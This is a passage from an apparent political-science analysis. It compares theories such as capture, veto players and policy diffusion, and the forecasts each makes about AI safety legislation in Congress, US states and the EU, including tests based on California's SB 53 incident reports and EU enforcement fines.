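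| Capture, loose version | Only if the law overrides state laws | No | Yes, if the largest developers ask for it | Congress enacts duties and leaves state laws in force |
| Wilson's typology | Yes, after the 2026 break-ins | Yes | No | Legislators again pass only duties that cost developers little |
| Veto players | No, unless the bill gives Trump something he wants, such as preemption | Yes, where one party holds the governorship and both chambers | No | Trump signs strict duties and gets nothing in return |
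| Diffusion | Yes, since the EU and South Korea have such laws | Yes, in wording close to California's | No forecast | No state follows, or new laws owe nothing to earlier ones |
| Epistemic communities | Only if government experts recommend it | Only if a state's own experts recommend it | No forecast | Governments reject the clear advice of experts they appointed |
| Policy feedback | No forecast | No forecast | No | The EU weakens duties that have applied since 2025 |

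Congress will be the most informative case, because the theories disagree most there. If it passes a law that imposes binding duties without limiting state laws, that will be strong evidence against the veto-player model, unless Democrats find the votes to override a veto. Under Kingdon's framework, a new Congress, finished drafts and a year of alarming incidents are about the best conditions for a law, so a year that ends without a floor vote will count heavily against it. A law that combines moderate duties with limits on state laws would fit Leicht's account, capture theory and the veto-player model about equally well. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know who insisted on which clause.

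Four of the nine theories predict another state law, so one more adoption won't show which of the four is right. The law's wording will be better evidence. California must publish its first summary of reported incidents in January 2027, and a legislature that cited it, or changed its own bill because of it, would be the first in this field to have learned from results. California is now harder to forecast because Newsom's term ends in January, and the veto-player rule can't produce a forecast there until his successor takes a position on SB 53 or a stricter bill.

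The EU's model duties have survived one amendment, and only the loose version of capture predicts that they will be at risk in 2027. The enforcement cases are a better test of that theory than another amendment, because the Commission can fine a developer without the approval of Parliament or the Council. If it finds serious breaches but settles every case without a penalty, the companies will have used delay and pressure to get what they failed to get from legislators. A large fine on an American developer, imposed despite Trump's threats, would count strongly against capture. Either result would be consistent with the policy feedback rule, because the duties would still be law.
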